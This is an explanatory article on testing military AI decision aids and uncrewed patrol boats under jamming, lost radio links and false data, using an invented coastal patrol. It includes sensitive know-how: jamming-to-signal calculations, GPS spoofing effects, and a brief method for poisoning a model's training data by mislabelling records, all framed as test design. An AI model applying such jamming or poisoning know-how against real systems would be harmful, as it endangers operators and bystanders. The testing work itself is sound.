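# Testing AI decision aids in simulations and exercises under jamming, lost links and false data

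## What is being tested, and what would count as passing?

Armed forces rely on two kinds of software that can go wrong when a radio link fails. A decision aid gathers information and recommends an action, which a person accepts or rejects. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions itself, such as an uncrewed boat that finds its own way home after losing contact with its operator. Either may contain artificial intelligence (AI), today mostly machine learning, in which a program derives its procedure from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Before trusting such software, armed forces and their suppliers test it in computer simulations and in the field, with some links cut and some data missing, late or false.

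AI and autonomy are different. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as people delegating a task to a machine, and AI as one means of performing that task. A model that ranks ships on a screen is AI without autonomy, and the guidebook does not cover decision aids that do not physically act.

AI decision aids are arriving quickly. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems.

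### An invented patrol

Suppose eight uncrewed boats watch a stretch of coast. Each has a radar, a camera and a satellite-navigation receiver. Every minute, each boat reports its own position and the position, course and likely type of each vessel in view. A decision aid ashore merges the reports into one picture of about twenty vessels and recommends which of them the only patrol ship should inspect. An inspection takes two hours. An officer reads the recommendation and decides whether to send the ship.

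Plenty can go wrong before the officer sees anything, and the same trouble can have an innocent cause or a hostile one.

| What the aid receives | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from boat 3 | Broken antenna | Jamming: radio noise drowns the signal |
| Boat 5's reports, twenty minutes late | Crowded satellite channel | Jamming that forces the boat to send again and again |
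| A position for boat 6 that is three nautical miles off | Faulty receiver | Spoofing: a counterfeit navigation signal |
| Two different positions for one vessel, from boats 2 and 7 | Badly aligned radar | Spoofing of one of the two boats |

If a report arrives twenty minutes late, the patrol ship may set off for empty water, because a vessel making 12 knots covers four nautical miles in that time. An error in a boat's own position also affects its reports of other vessels, because it calculates their positions from its own. If boat 6's position is wrong by three miles, every vessel it reports will be off by three miles too, and a vessel that boat 7 also detects may appear twice in the picture. When two boats report different positions for the same vessel, the aid can pick one, show the officer both, or average them, which puts the vessel where neither boat detected it.

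### When the link drops

In the patrol as described, the officer decides. The Department of Defense calls this arrangement "human in the loop" and gives the example of a decision support system that makes recommendations for a person to decide on. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts without human input or oversight.

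A lost link can turn a decision aid into an autonomous system without any change to the code. For example, each boat might carry a copy of the ranking software, which proposes the vessel the boat should follow next, while an operator ashore approves each proposal. If the link fails, the boat can stop, go home, keep following the same vessel, or act on its own top-ranked proposal. If its designers chose the last of these, the boat is now choosing which vessel to follow without human approval. Some designers may also let a proposal take effect when nobody objects within, say, sixty seconds. This has the same result, because nobody can object while the link is down and every proposal takes effect.

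The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive since replaced by a 2023 version, required semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The patrol's unarmed boats would fall outside both versions, but they raise the same design question of what a system may do when it loses contact with its operator. In a commentary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that software may execute without fresh human input. A tester can plot how the permission state changes as the link drops and returns. A tester who runs the system only with good links has tested it as a decision aid, but may be approving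 a system that acts without fresh human input when the link drops.

### Accident and attack

"Degraded communications" covers any link that is cut, intermittent, slow or short of capacity, whatever the cause, including hills, weather, range and jamming. Data faults are separate, since a perfect link can still deliver a wrong position. Whether anyone caused the problem deliberately is another separate question. The 2012 directive lists communications degradation, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks as distinct causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that quoted the list when the directive came out.

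Some attacks do not involve the radio link. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the data used to train and test a model in a way its developers may overlook. In the patrol's case, somebody could add several hundred smuggling runs labelled as fishing trips to the training records a year before the first boat sails. The guidebook uses the term "adversarial instances" for inputs crafted to fool a model after training, such as camouflage that confuses image-recognition software but not a human observer.

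A tester should care who caused a fault, even if the screen looks the same, because an opponent can choose which boat to silence. Suppose only one of the eight boats can see the smuggler. If a random breakdown silences one boat, there is a one in eight chance that it is that boat. If the smuggler's friends own a jammer and know where the boats are, the chance is close to 100%. A thousand simulated patrols with random breakdowns would produce a respectable average but reveal very little about deliberate jamming. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) accordingly requires confidence that they will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

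### Robustness, resilience and reasons

Robustness is how little performance falls when conditions worsen, and an average can hide a large fall in particular conditions. For example, an aid might pick the right vessel in 90 of 100 simulated patrols when all boats report, and in 84 of 100 when two boats, drawn at random, are silent. Boat 4, which lies off the harbour mouth, is one of the silent pair in 25 of those 100 patrols. If the aid is right in only 16 of these 25 but in 68 of the other 75, nearly all of the drop comes from patrols in which boat 4 is silent. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook defines robustness by the worst case, as the ability to avoid unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission. Under that definition, the small average drop is weak evidence that the aid is robust.

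Resilience is how well a system keeps its essential function under disruption and recovers afterwards, so a test has to measure it over time. Two aids might do equally badly during a ten-minute blackout, and a test that stops when the links return would score them the same. But one then discards the backlog and is accurate again within two minutes, while the other processes the backlog in order of arrival and shows the officer old positions for half an hour.

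Fast recovery is not always desirable, though. Oktenli argues in his Modern War Institute piece that a weapon should lose permissions at once and regain them slowly, on sustained evidence. Otherwise, an enemy who jams in pulses can control when the weapon may fire. This argument applies only partly to a screen ashore, where showing a fresh position a little too early does less harm. Even so, it means testers need to define "recovered" before they time recovery.

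Interpretability and explainability are different, though people often use the words as synonyms. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly. If the aid scored each vessel by adding up five numbers, for speed, distance from port and so on, the officer could redo the sum on paper. Machine-learning models can seldom be followed this way. The Department of Defense notes that computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and that these generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. Such a model may still be explainable, if some method can give its reasons in a form that is true to how it works and useful to the person reading them. "This vessel switched off its transponder" is useful to an officer, but it is a false explanation if the model actually based the ranking on the vessel's length. Missing data can also weaken an explanation,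 as when the reason given is "boat 5 saw it change course" and boat 5's last report is forty minutes old.

### Tests, exercises, experiments and demonstrations

Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation compares those data with stated criteria. Richard and colleagues separate both from the decision to field the system, which also depends on operational need, cost and schedule and is usually made by someone outside the test organisation. A system that does badly in evaluation can still be fielded if the alternative is worse.

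In this work, verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the need. Suppose the specification requires the patrol's aid to discard reports more than fifteen minutes old. If a tester confirms that it does, the aid passes verification. But on a day of slow links, when most reports arrive twenty minutes old, the aid discards nearly all of them and shows the officer an almost empty sea. Validation should catch that problem. Simulations need the same two checks. Verification compares the simulation with its developers' description, and validation determines how closely it matches the real world for its intended use.

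Testers sort simulations by how much of them is real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment, so eight boats go to sea. In a virtual one, the officer is real but the boats exist only in software. In a constructive one, the officer is software too, which lets a tester run ten thousand patrols over a weekend. All three types vary widely in how faithfully they reproduce jamming, from a switch that turns a boat off to a calculation of radio propagation.

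The terms exercise, experiment and demonstration describe an event's purpose, and any of the three can use any kind of simulation. An exercise trains people. *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (National Academies, 2004) uses the US military dictionary's definition of a field exercise, in which one side takes part with real soldiers and weapons, but the opposing force "may be imaginary or in outline". This is fine for practising procedures but is a poor way to find out what a determined jammer would do.

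An experiment is meant "to explore the effects of manipulating a variable", according to a definition quoted in a briefing by the Army Test and Evaluation Command. For the patrol, that means running the same situation twice, once with boat 4 silent and once without, and comparing the recommendations. Exercises and experiments compete for the same ships and crews, and the US Army has tried to combine them. An article from ALSA, a centre that the US services run jointly, describes how the Army picked the exercise Orient Shield 19 and the experiment Cyber Blitz 19 to pilot this approach. The two aims conflict because a commander with three days at sea wants variety, while an experimenter wants to repeat the same hour.

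The Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* describes demonstrations as evaluations designed to determine whether a prototype can do what its makers developed it to do. One success is enough to show that it can, so an aid that fails half the time will still pass a single demonstration half the time. The organisers also normally choose the place, the weather and the scenario, and they have every reason to choose ones in which the prototype does well. A successful demonstration therefore shows little more than that the system can work, and is weak evidence of how it will perform when somebody else picks the conditions. A failed demonstration is far more informative, because the system failed even under conditions its supporters chose.

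The labels are unreliable in practice. The Command and Control Research Program's *Code of Best Practice Experimentation* (2002) lists demonstration as one of three uses of experiments, alongside discovery and hypothesis testing. Its editors, David Alberts and Richard Hayes, complained that many Defense Department activities called experiments had been less valuable than they could have been. They also said that no single experiment is safe from human error or unforeseen variables, and that only repetition can confirm a result. When a supplier announces a successful experiment under jamming, it is worth asking what the organisers varied and what result would have counted as failure.

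### "It passed"

Suppose the supplier reports that the aid passed a trial of 200 simulated patrols, putting the right vessel at the top of the list in 170 of them, or 85 per cent. In 160 easy patrols, all eight boats reported, and the aid was right in 152, or 95 per cent. In the 40 hard ones, three boats were silent, and it was right in 18, or 45 per cent. The overall score depends on the mix of patrols as much as on the software. With 190 easy patrols and 10 hard ones, the same aid would have scored about 92 per cent.

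The test conditions have to be stated, and for machine learning they have to be stated narrowly. The Department of Defense warns that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input and depend in complicated ways on their training data, which undermines any attempt to generalise from particular tests. Good results with no boats silent and with four silent would not guarantee good results with two, whereas an engineer who has loaded a crane with ten tonnes and with twenty can usually trust it at fifteen.

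Testers also have to state in advance whether they are testing the aid alone or an officer using it. The 200 patrols had no officer in them. A real officer might overrule the aid's worst suggestions or might accept them all, and Richard and colleagues treat the operator's reliance on the system as a performance variable in itself.

Success could be measured by how often the aid ranks the right vessel first or, more leniently, among the top three. Neither measure distinguishes a wasted inspection from a smuggler's escape, though the coastguard may care much more about the escape. Both also give a score of zero to an aid that declines to recommend anything while half its boats are silent, even though that may be the best response of any aid tested.

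The last choice is the acceptable failure rate, which determines how much testing is enough. An aid that fails on one patrol in twenty has a little under a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 independent patrols without a failure (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049). A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below one in twenty therefore needs 59 patrols without a failure, all under the conditions in question.

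With all four in place, a requirement for the patrol might read: "In simulation, without an officer, and with three of the eight boats silent at random, the aid puts the right vessel first in at least 80 patrols out of 100." The wording makes clear that the requirement doesn't cover false positions or a jammer who chooses which boats to silence. The supplier's aid was right in 18 of 40 hard patrols, so it failed this requirement.

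## How does a simulation reproduce jamming, lost links and false data?

A simulation can silence three of a patrol's eight boats with a line of code that deletes their reports. This shows how the aid performs without those reports, but not which boats a real jammer would silence, for how long, or what would restore contact. Those things depend on radio power and distance, so more detailed simulations model the radio links and use them to calculate which messages the aid receives.

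### From radio power to a lost message

A jammer has to deliver enough power to a receiver to drown the wanted signal. In free space, with nothing to block or reflect the waves, the power that arrives falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter as much. The ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver is therefore:

J/S = (P_J G_J / P_T G_T) × (d_T / d_J)²

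J and S are the jamming power and the signal power that arrive at the receiver. P_J and P_T are the powers that the jammer and the wanted transmitter send out. G_J and G_T are their antenna gains, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver. d_J and d_T are their distances from the receiver. The receiver's antenna gain cancels out if it is the same towards the jammer and the transmitter, and the wavelength cancels out if both use the same frequency.

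Suppose boat 4 reports with a 1-watt radio from 10 km away, and the smuggler's friends run a 10-watt jammer 20 km from the shore station. With equal antenna gains, J/S is 10 × (10/20)² = 2.5, or about 4 decibels. The two signals are equally strong when the boat is 6.3 km out. At 5 km, the ratio falls to 10 × (5/20)² = 0.625, so the boat's signal is stronger. Engineers call this "burning through" the jamming. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, complains that people emphasize the jammer's strength at the receiver when the distance between the two radios deserves just as much emphasis.

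The ratio that breaks a link depends on the radio. Some radios spread each signal over a wide band and can recover it even when the noise is much stronger, while others fail well before the jamming matches the signal. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains that only jamming power inside the receiver's passband, the range of frequencies it lets in, counts. If the smuggler's friends don't know which channel boat 4 uses and spread their 10 watts evenly over ten channels, only 1 watt is on that channel, and the ratio at 10 km drops from 2.5 to 0.25.

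The simulation has to apply the formula separately to each receiver. The textbook *EW 102* gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft sending data to its ground station, where the jammer must overpower the signal at the ground receiver. Orders going the other way arrive at a different receiver. Suppose the shore station sends its orders at 20 watts and the jammer is 15 km from boat 4. At the boat, J/S is (10/20) × (10/15)² ≈ 0.22, so the boat can probably still receive orders while its reports fail to reach the officer. The officer can then still steer a boat that no longer appears on the screen. A simulation with one on/off switch per boat cannot reproduce this, because the switch cuts both directions at once.

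Over the sea, the free-space formula may give the wrong answer. Some of the signal bounces off the water and, at long range, largely cancels the part that arrives directly. Received power then falls roughly as the fourth power of distance. If the jammer's antenna is no higher than the boat's, the ratio at 10 km becomes 10 × (10/20)⁴ = 0.625, so boat 4 gets through where the free-space formula predicted it would be jammed. A "two-ray" model accounts for this reflection. CORE's *EMANE (Extendable Mobile Ad-hoc Network Emulator)*, part of the manual for a free network emulator, contains a sample configuration that uses one. The sample also sets the noise mode to "none", a setting worth checking before adding a jammer.

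Some software does these calculations for a whole area. The Jammer Effectiveness Model of the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, calculates a jammer's footprint and how received power varies with distance. It also analyses a jammer's effect on a network, but only for up to five radios, which is too few for the patrol's nine.

EMANE, free software that the US Naval Research Laboratory and Adjacent Link develop, then works out which messages arrive. When one simulated radio sends a message, every other simulated radio gets a copy and calculates how much power it would have received. The software drops messages too weak for the receiver and sorts the rest into valid signals and noise. For a valid signal, most of EMANE's radio models compare the signal with the noise and interference, use a curve to find the error rate, and use that rate in determining whether to deliver the message.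 Adjacent Link's *emane-jammer-simple* simulates a jammer, also without a transmitter, by generating messages whose headers describe the jamming. The simulated radios process these messages like any others.

The curve is a weak point. In his Wi-Fi thesis, *An Improved 802.11b Interference Model for Network Simulation*, Bosaw found that many simulators treat interference as white noise, a steady hiss, because it simplifies the calculation. This causes significant inaccuracies in many scenarios. A steady hiss would be a poor substitute for a jammer that transmits in pulses, for example.

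### Long outages

The University of Washington's *EE 595 Experiment 0* (2019), a course exercise, describes the last step of the chain as a coin toss. If the curve gives an error rate of 9 per cent, the simulated receiver has a 9 per cent chance of rejecting each packet. As long as the signal and the noise stay constant, each toss is independent of the one before.

Real losses tend to come in bursts. *Relationships between Gilbert-Elliot Burst Error Model Parameters and Error Statistics* (Pieper and Voran, 2023) lists some of the reasons. A moving receiver can pass behind a building and lose many messages in a row, and interference that comes and goes can cause bursts even between two stationary radios. A stationary receiver at the very edge of radio coverage, however, may suffer independent errors.

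The Gilbert–Elliott model is a simple way to simulate a link that drops out intermittently. The link is in one of two states, good or bad. In the simplest version, every message gets through in the good state and none in the bad state. Before each message, the link switches from good to bad with probability p, or from bad to good with probability r. Over a long run, the link loses a share p/(p + r) of all messages, and an outage lasts 1/r messages on average.

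With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the link loses 0.01/0.11, or 9.1 per cent, of its messages, in outages that average ten messages. After one message fails, the chance that the next nine also fail is 0.9^9, or 39 per cent. If losses were independent at the same average rate, that chance would be 0.091^9, or about 4 in 10 billion.

The bursty and independent models both lose one report in eleven. At one report a minute, however, boat 4 would have an outage of ten minutes or more about five times a day under the bursty model and about once every 54,000 years under the independent one. A test that matches only the average loss will therefore almost never expose the aid to a long outage, and the aid may do well just by filling one-minute gaps.

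Measurements support the model, but they did not come from jammed boats. In *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services*, Haßlinger and Hohlfeld fitted it to recorded internet traffic and found that simple models of this type captured the pattern of losses. Testers can also make the model more detailed. Pieper and Voran describe a version in which some messages survive the bad state, and another in which a few also fail in the good state. They advise weighing the added realism against the added complexity, because some recordings of errors will not justify the extra parameters.

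The model fits jamming less well. In the simplest version, an outage has the same 10 per cent chance of ending at the next message whether it has lasted one minute or fifty, so only about 5 per cent of outages reach half an hour. A jammer can stay on for half an hour while the smuggler lands. It can also silence several boats at once, because they all report to the same shore station. If a simulation gives each of the eight boats its own independent copy of the model, all eight will be silent together for only about five minutes in every billion.

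### The cost of a late report

A late report can do more harm than a missing one, because it still shows the officer a vessel at a position it may have left. A vessel making 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, covers 900 metres in a minute. If the report is a minute old, the vessel could be anywhere within 900 metres of the reported position, an area of about 2.5 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the radius is 18 km and the area is about 1,000 square kilometres.

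The aid can reduce the error by assuming that the vessel held its course and moving the mark accordingly. This removes most of the error for a ferry but increases it for a smuggler who turned round just after the report. In that case, a minute-old report can put the mark nearly 1.8 km from the vessel. Simulated patrols in which every vessel sails in a straight line would therefore overstate the method's accuracy.

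Variable delays can also put reports in the wrong order. The Linux manual's *tc-netem(8)*, which describes a tool for disrupting network traffic, gives an example with an average delay of 100 milliseconds that varies by up to 75. One packet takes 100 milliseconds, and a second, sent one millisecond later, takes 50 and arrives first. The same can happen to the patrol's reports when delays run to minutes. An aid that sorts reports by arrival time will then show a vessel jumping backwards. Sorting by observation time fixes this if the boat's clock is right. Many systems set their clocks by satellite navigation, so a counterfeit signal can corrupt the time as well as the position.

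### Putting faults into the data

A tester can make data missing or late by interfering with the network, without changing the aid. The Linux tool can drop, delay, duplicate or reorder packets, or slow the whole link down. Its built-in options for packet loss include independent losses and the Gilbert–Elliott model. It also accepts a seed, a starting number for its random choices, so a tester can run two versions of the aid against the same sequence of losses. Duplicates are worth testing separately, because an aid that counts the same sighting twice may treat the repeat as confirmation.

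A simulation needs to distinguish a missing report from a report of no vessels. If boat 3 reports that it can see no vessels, that is useful information, but if it sends no report, the sea around it may be full of ships. A tester who represents both cases as an empty list removes a difference the aid should detect.

False data are harder to produce. The Linux tool can corrupt a packet at a random position, but networks usually detect the damage and discard the packet, which produces another missing report. To create a believable false position, a tester has to put it in the message itself or, better, in the boat's navigation software. CORE's manual has an example that connects EMANE to gpsd, a program that passes satellite-navigation readings to other software. With a similar setup, a tester could keep two positions for boat 6, a true one that determines how its radio and radar behave and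 a false one that goes to its navigation software.

Keeping both positions matters most for autonomous boats. Suppose a counterfeit signal makes boat 6 calculate that it has drifted three miles east. It will steer west to correct the supposed drift, which will take it off course. A tester who takes a recording of a normal patrol and shifts boat 6's reported positions three miles east will reproduce the false position, but not the turn.

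Contradictory data need at least two sources. The tester changes boat 2's report of a vessel, leaves boat 7's alone, and sees how the aid handles the disagreement. A difference of fifty metres could be ordinary radar error and one of five miles is an obvious conflict, so the difficult cases lie in between. If the tester shifts both boats' reports by the same amount, the reports agree but are both false, and an aid that relies on comparing boats would miss the error.

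Poisoned training data differ from all of these because the fault is already in the model, and every report on the day of the patrol may be complete, on time and true. To reproduce this fault, a tester can mislabel some smuggling runs in a copy of the training records, train a second model on that copy, and run both models through identical patrols. Testing a different amount of mislabelled data requires another round of training. The tester also needs correctly labelled records to score the results, since the poisoned model's mistakes would be scored as correct against records with the same false labels.

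The one large drawback of scripted faults is that they don't respond to what the system does. Suppose the aid detects the jamming and recommends bringing boat 4 in from 10 km to 5 km. By the free-space formula, the jamming ratio falls to 0.625 and the reports may well return. But a script that silences boat 4 for twenty minutes will keep it silent wherever it moves, so the test won't show that the advice was good. A script may be enough for an aid that only ranks vessels, but if the aid moves boats, the simulation should recalculate the links as they move.

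### Four ways to run the test

In a software-only simulation, the boats, radios, sea and network are all code. *RealTime*, from the manual for the widely used network simulator ns-3, explains that simulated time normally jumps from one event to the next. A ten-minute blackout in which little happens may therefore take a fraction of a second to simulate, which keeps the cost low. With the same code and random seed, the results should repeat exactly. The drawback is that everything in the test, including the radio's reaction to jamming, is somebody's model.

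Network emulation runs the actual software over simulated radio links. According to the Naval Research Laboratory's *EMANE*, the purpose is to subject network and application software to the conditions it would meet in a real mobile network. When CORE and EMANE are used together, EMANE imitates the radios and their access to the channel, while CORE handles the layers above, such as routing, and runs the applications. The patrol's aid could run unmodified, as though its messages came from eight boats at sea. Ottens, Deutschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ns-3 Real-Time Emulation*, note that this saves developers from building separate simulation models of their applications.

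The real software runs in real time, so simulating a four-hour patrol takes four hours. The computers running the test can also affect the results. If the aid reacts late, the cause may be the simulated jamming or an overloaded computer. CORE's manual tells users who spread a test over several machines to synchronise the clocks first, because some EMANE models are sensitive to timing. It also warns that control traffic on the same network could affect the delay and capacity of the simulated links.

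*Reproducing Measured MANET Radio Performances Using the EMANE Framework* shows how to set up the EMANE emulator so that it reproduces the measured throughput and round-trip time of real tactical radios. Throughput and round-trip time don't measure how long outages last, so a tester who cares about outages would have to measure their length as well.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing puts real equipment into simulated surroundings. Testers might connect the patrol's radios by cable, weaken the signals to imitate 10 km of sea, and feed in jamming through another cable. The radios then react as they really would, and almost no signal leaks out of the laboratory. ns-3's *Emulation Overview* describes a related arrangement at the ORBIT testbed, a grid of 400 Wi-Fi radios, in which simulated computers communicate over real radio hardware. A laboratory can repeat a hardware-in-the-loop test fairly closely,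 but somebody has to buy, connect and calibrate the equipment, and the test still leaves out the effects of waves and headlands.

Live jamming includes the sea, the weather and a real jammer, but it costs the most. It is also hard to repeat, because the boats never take quite the same course twice and the jammer's operators change what they do.

| Method | What is real | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
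|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only simulation | Perhaps the AI model | Lowest | Only as good as the models of radio, network and jammer | Exact, with the same code and seed |
| Network emulation | The aid and its network software | Low, but runs in real time | Real software, imitated radio | Same losses, slightly different timing |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Radios or other equipment as well | Higher | Real radios, simplified surroundings | Good in a controlled laboratory |
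| Live jamming | Boats, radios, jammer and sea | Highest | Real surroundings, but perhaps an unrealistic jammer | Poor |

The Department of Defense recommends extensive modelling and simulation for autonomous systems, together with live, virtual and constructive testing. For the patrol, that could mean simulating ten thousand patrols to find the dangerous combinations of silent boats, emulating a few dozen patrols to see how the real software handles those combinations, and spending two or three days at sea to check the unexpected results.

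### Permission to jam

Jamming satellite navigation at a test range can also affect airliners and nearby towns. According to the defence news outlet C4ISRNET, tests in the United States that interfere with navigation or communications signals need approval under the rules of the Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. Outside military installations, testers also need a waiver to fly a drone beyond its operator's sight. CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing* reported that at least some of the Army's counter-drone training involves no jamming, partly because the US restricts jamming at home.

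The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had trouble finding a place for its June 2025 test of drones under jamming. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, had started looking the previous summer. Ukraine was his first choice, and he told C4ISRNET that there was "no better place in the world to test". But political strain between Washington and Kyiv made approval unlikely, and the other foreign sites his team considered had restrictions similar to those in the US. Many US ranges lack the equipment for jamming tests, and complex weapons programmes compete for time at the best ones, such as White Sands in New Mexico.

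DIU chose a range near Fort Wainwright in Alaska, which is remote enough for jamming to bother fewer people and has nearly 21 hours of daylight in late June. The Army's 11th Airborne Division brought the jammers, but on the first day they did not have the effect DIU wanted. Much of the equipment was over 20 years old and dated from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, whereas modern jammers can shift frequency and evade detection. Results had improved by the end of the second day, partly because the testers had switched from jamming the drones' control links to jamming their satellite navigation.

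DIU used real jamming, but it represented an out-of-date opponent. A software model of a modern jammer might have represented the opponent more realistically, despite getting the Alaskan terrain wrong. The change of target also makes the days hard to compare, since a drone that did better on day three than on day one may have improved or may have faced different jamming.

Some companies go to Ukraine to test on their own. Chris Bonzagni, a former DIU manager whose firm helps American drone companies test there, told C4ISRNET that well-funded start-ups can manage the logistics but smaller ones cannot. DIU has also set up a Range Strike Group to look for new sites and ways to simplify the approvals. One of its leaders, Will Ryan, asked whether the same policies should apply as strictly in remote Alaska as near New York City.

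The U.S. Army widened access to test ranges in August 2026, when it announced that companies could request time at four ranges in the United States and one in Morocco (*Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*, 2026). Companies don't need an existing government contract, as Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026) also reported. The Army planned an event at Camp Grayling in Michigan for the week of 13 September, with electronic warfare conditions like those in Ukraine, and expected to repeat it every quarter. It warned that companies might not get the place or dates they wanted because capacity was limited.

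Tests on a large range can still affect people nearby. Michigan Public reported in *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* (2026) that seventeen companies were due at the camp from 7 to 22 November for a separate round of drone tests, which would close about 21,600 acres to the public. The closure would include the opening of the firearm deer season on 15 November, and one family would lose a campsite it had used since 1930.

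## How is a test designed, and how is resilience measured?

In the simplest useful test of jamming, the tester runs the same patrol twice, once with the jammer off and once with it on, keeping the vessels, weather and random seed the same. If the aid recommends a different vessel in the jammed run, the tester can attribute the change to the jamming rather than to a harder patrol.

Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a tester simulates 200 patrols, each with and without jamming, and the aid picks the right vessel in 180 of them without jamming and in 160 with it. It is right both times in 156 patrols, only without jamming in 24, only with jamming in 4, and wrong both times in 16. Jamming lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points. With 200 unjammed patrols and 200 unrelated jammed ones, the same scores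 would give a margin of about 7 points, and the tester would need nearly twice as many patrols to reduce it to 5. The paired margin is smaller because a crowded, confusing patrol is hard in both runs, so much of its difficulty cancels out.

The individual pairs are also worth examining. The 24 patrols that went wrong only under jamming show what the jamming disrupted. The 4 that went right only under jamming may be due to luck, or the jamming may have blocked reports from one boat that were misleading the aid.

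Two runs with the same seed can still have different random events, because many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If jamming leads the aid to move boat 4 inshore, and the simulator draws one extra number for the radar there, every later draw shifts by one place. A fishing boat that stayed in port in the first run may then put to sea in the second. Giving the weather, each vessel and each radio link its own sequence prevents this. Some differences should remain, though, because a smuggler who sees boat 4 coming may well turn round. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, ran two aircraft simulators from the same seed to compare two collision-avoidance systems, and let the random events differ once the systems began to behave differently.

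### Choosing the conditions

Testers call each condition they vary a factor, and each value it takes a level. For the patrol, they might vary the number of silent boats (0, 1, 2 or 4), the delay in reports (0, 5, 20 or 60 minutes), the error in one boat's position (0, 1, 3 or 10 nautical miles), the number of vessels (10, 20, 40 or 80) and the wave height (0, 1, 2 or 4 metres). Five factors at four levels make 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. If each patrol lasts four hours and the actual software runs in real time, running every combination once on one test set-up would take about 170 days.

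Combinatorial testing is a shortcut. Instead of running every combination, the tester makes sure that every pair of settings occurs together in at least one run. With three factors at two levels, four runs are enough:

| Run | Silent boats | Delay | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 0 | 20 minutes | 3 miles |
| 3 | 3 | None | 3 miles |
| 4 | 3 | 20 minutes | None |

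Any two columns contain all four pairs of settings. The same method works for the five factors at four levels. There are 10 ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of levels for each choice, which makes 160 pairs. Each run covers 10 of them, so the tester needs at least 16 runs, and mathematicians have found a 16-run table that covers all 160.

None of the small table's four runs combines silent boats, late reports and a false position, which is probably the patrol that worries the officer most. The 16-run table covers only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three settings, so a fault that needs a particular three together has a three in four chance of being missed. A 64-run table would cover every combination of three, but could still miss a fault that needs four.

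The 16-run table also does not specify which boats go silent or when. It contains only one run for each pair of settings, so an aid that fails one time in ten under those settings will usually pass. The Department of Defense writes in its AI guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that the rapid pace of changes to the systems complicates testing further. Sixteen runs are few enough to repeat after every change and are useful for catching gross faults early, but they provide little evidence that an aid is reliable.

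### The resilience curve

A resilience curve shows how well an aid performs over time. To make one, a tester can line up many runs at the moment the jamming starts and plot the share of correct recommendations in each minute.

Take two invented aids, A and B, which are both right 90 per cent of the time until jamming starts at minute 10. The jamming lasts 20 minutes. Aid A falls to 50 per cent while it lasts, then climbs back to 90 per cent in a straight line over the next 10 minutes. Aid B falls only to 75 per cent but stays there for the rest of the hour. Their averages over 60 minutes are:

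A: (10 × 90 + 20 × 50 + 10 × 70 + 20 × 90) / 60 = 73.3 per cent

B: (10 × 90 + 50 × 75) / 60 = 77.5 per cent

The average makes B look better, even though B never recovers. Three other numbers describe the shape of the curve. The drop is the distance from the level before jamming to the lowest point. The recovery time here runs from the start of jamming until the aid returns to its earlier level. The area lost is the area between the curve and the level the aid would have kept without jamming.

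| Measure | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 60 minutes | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Drop | 40 points | 15 points |
| Recovery time | 30 minutes | Not within the hour |
| Area lost in 60 minutes | 1,000 point-minutes | 750 point-minutes |
| Time below 70% | 25 minutes | None |
| Time below 80% | 27.5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average over 120 minutes | 81.7% | 76.3% |

If the aid makes one recommendation a minute, 1,000 point-minutes correspond to ten extra wrong recommendations, and 750 to seven and a half. A's area stops growing at minute 40, but B's grows by 15 point-minutes every minute for as long as B stays at 75 per cent. The two areas are then equal at about minute 77, and after that A's is smaller. Which aid scores better therefore depends on the length of the test. The choice also depends on the level of accuracy an officer needs. An officer who can work with 70 per cent should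 prefer B, which never falls below it, whereas one who needs 80 per cent gets more usable minutes from A.

Which aid is better depends on the purpose. A smuggler who controls the jammer and needs 20 minutes to land would do well against A. On a twelve-hour patrol with one short burst of jamming, B would do far more damage than A.

The curve is an average and can mislead. A's 50 per cent could mean that it scored about 50 per cent in every run, or that it failed completely in half the runs and was unaffected in the other half. In the second case, the two groups of runs probably differ in some way, and the tester should look for that difference. The smooth recovery may also be a result of averaging. If the aid returns to normal instantly in each run, but at a random moment between minutes 30 and 40, the average over many runs will still be a straight slope. A tester should therefore record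 the recovery time of each run as well as that of the average.

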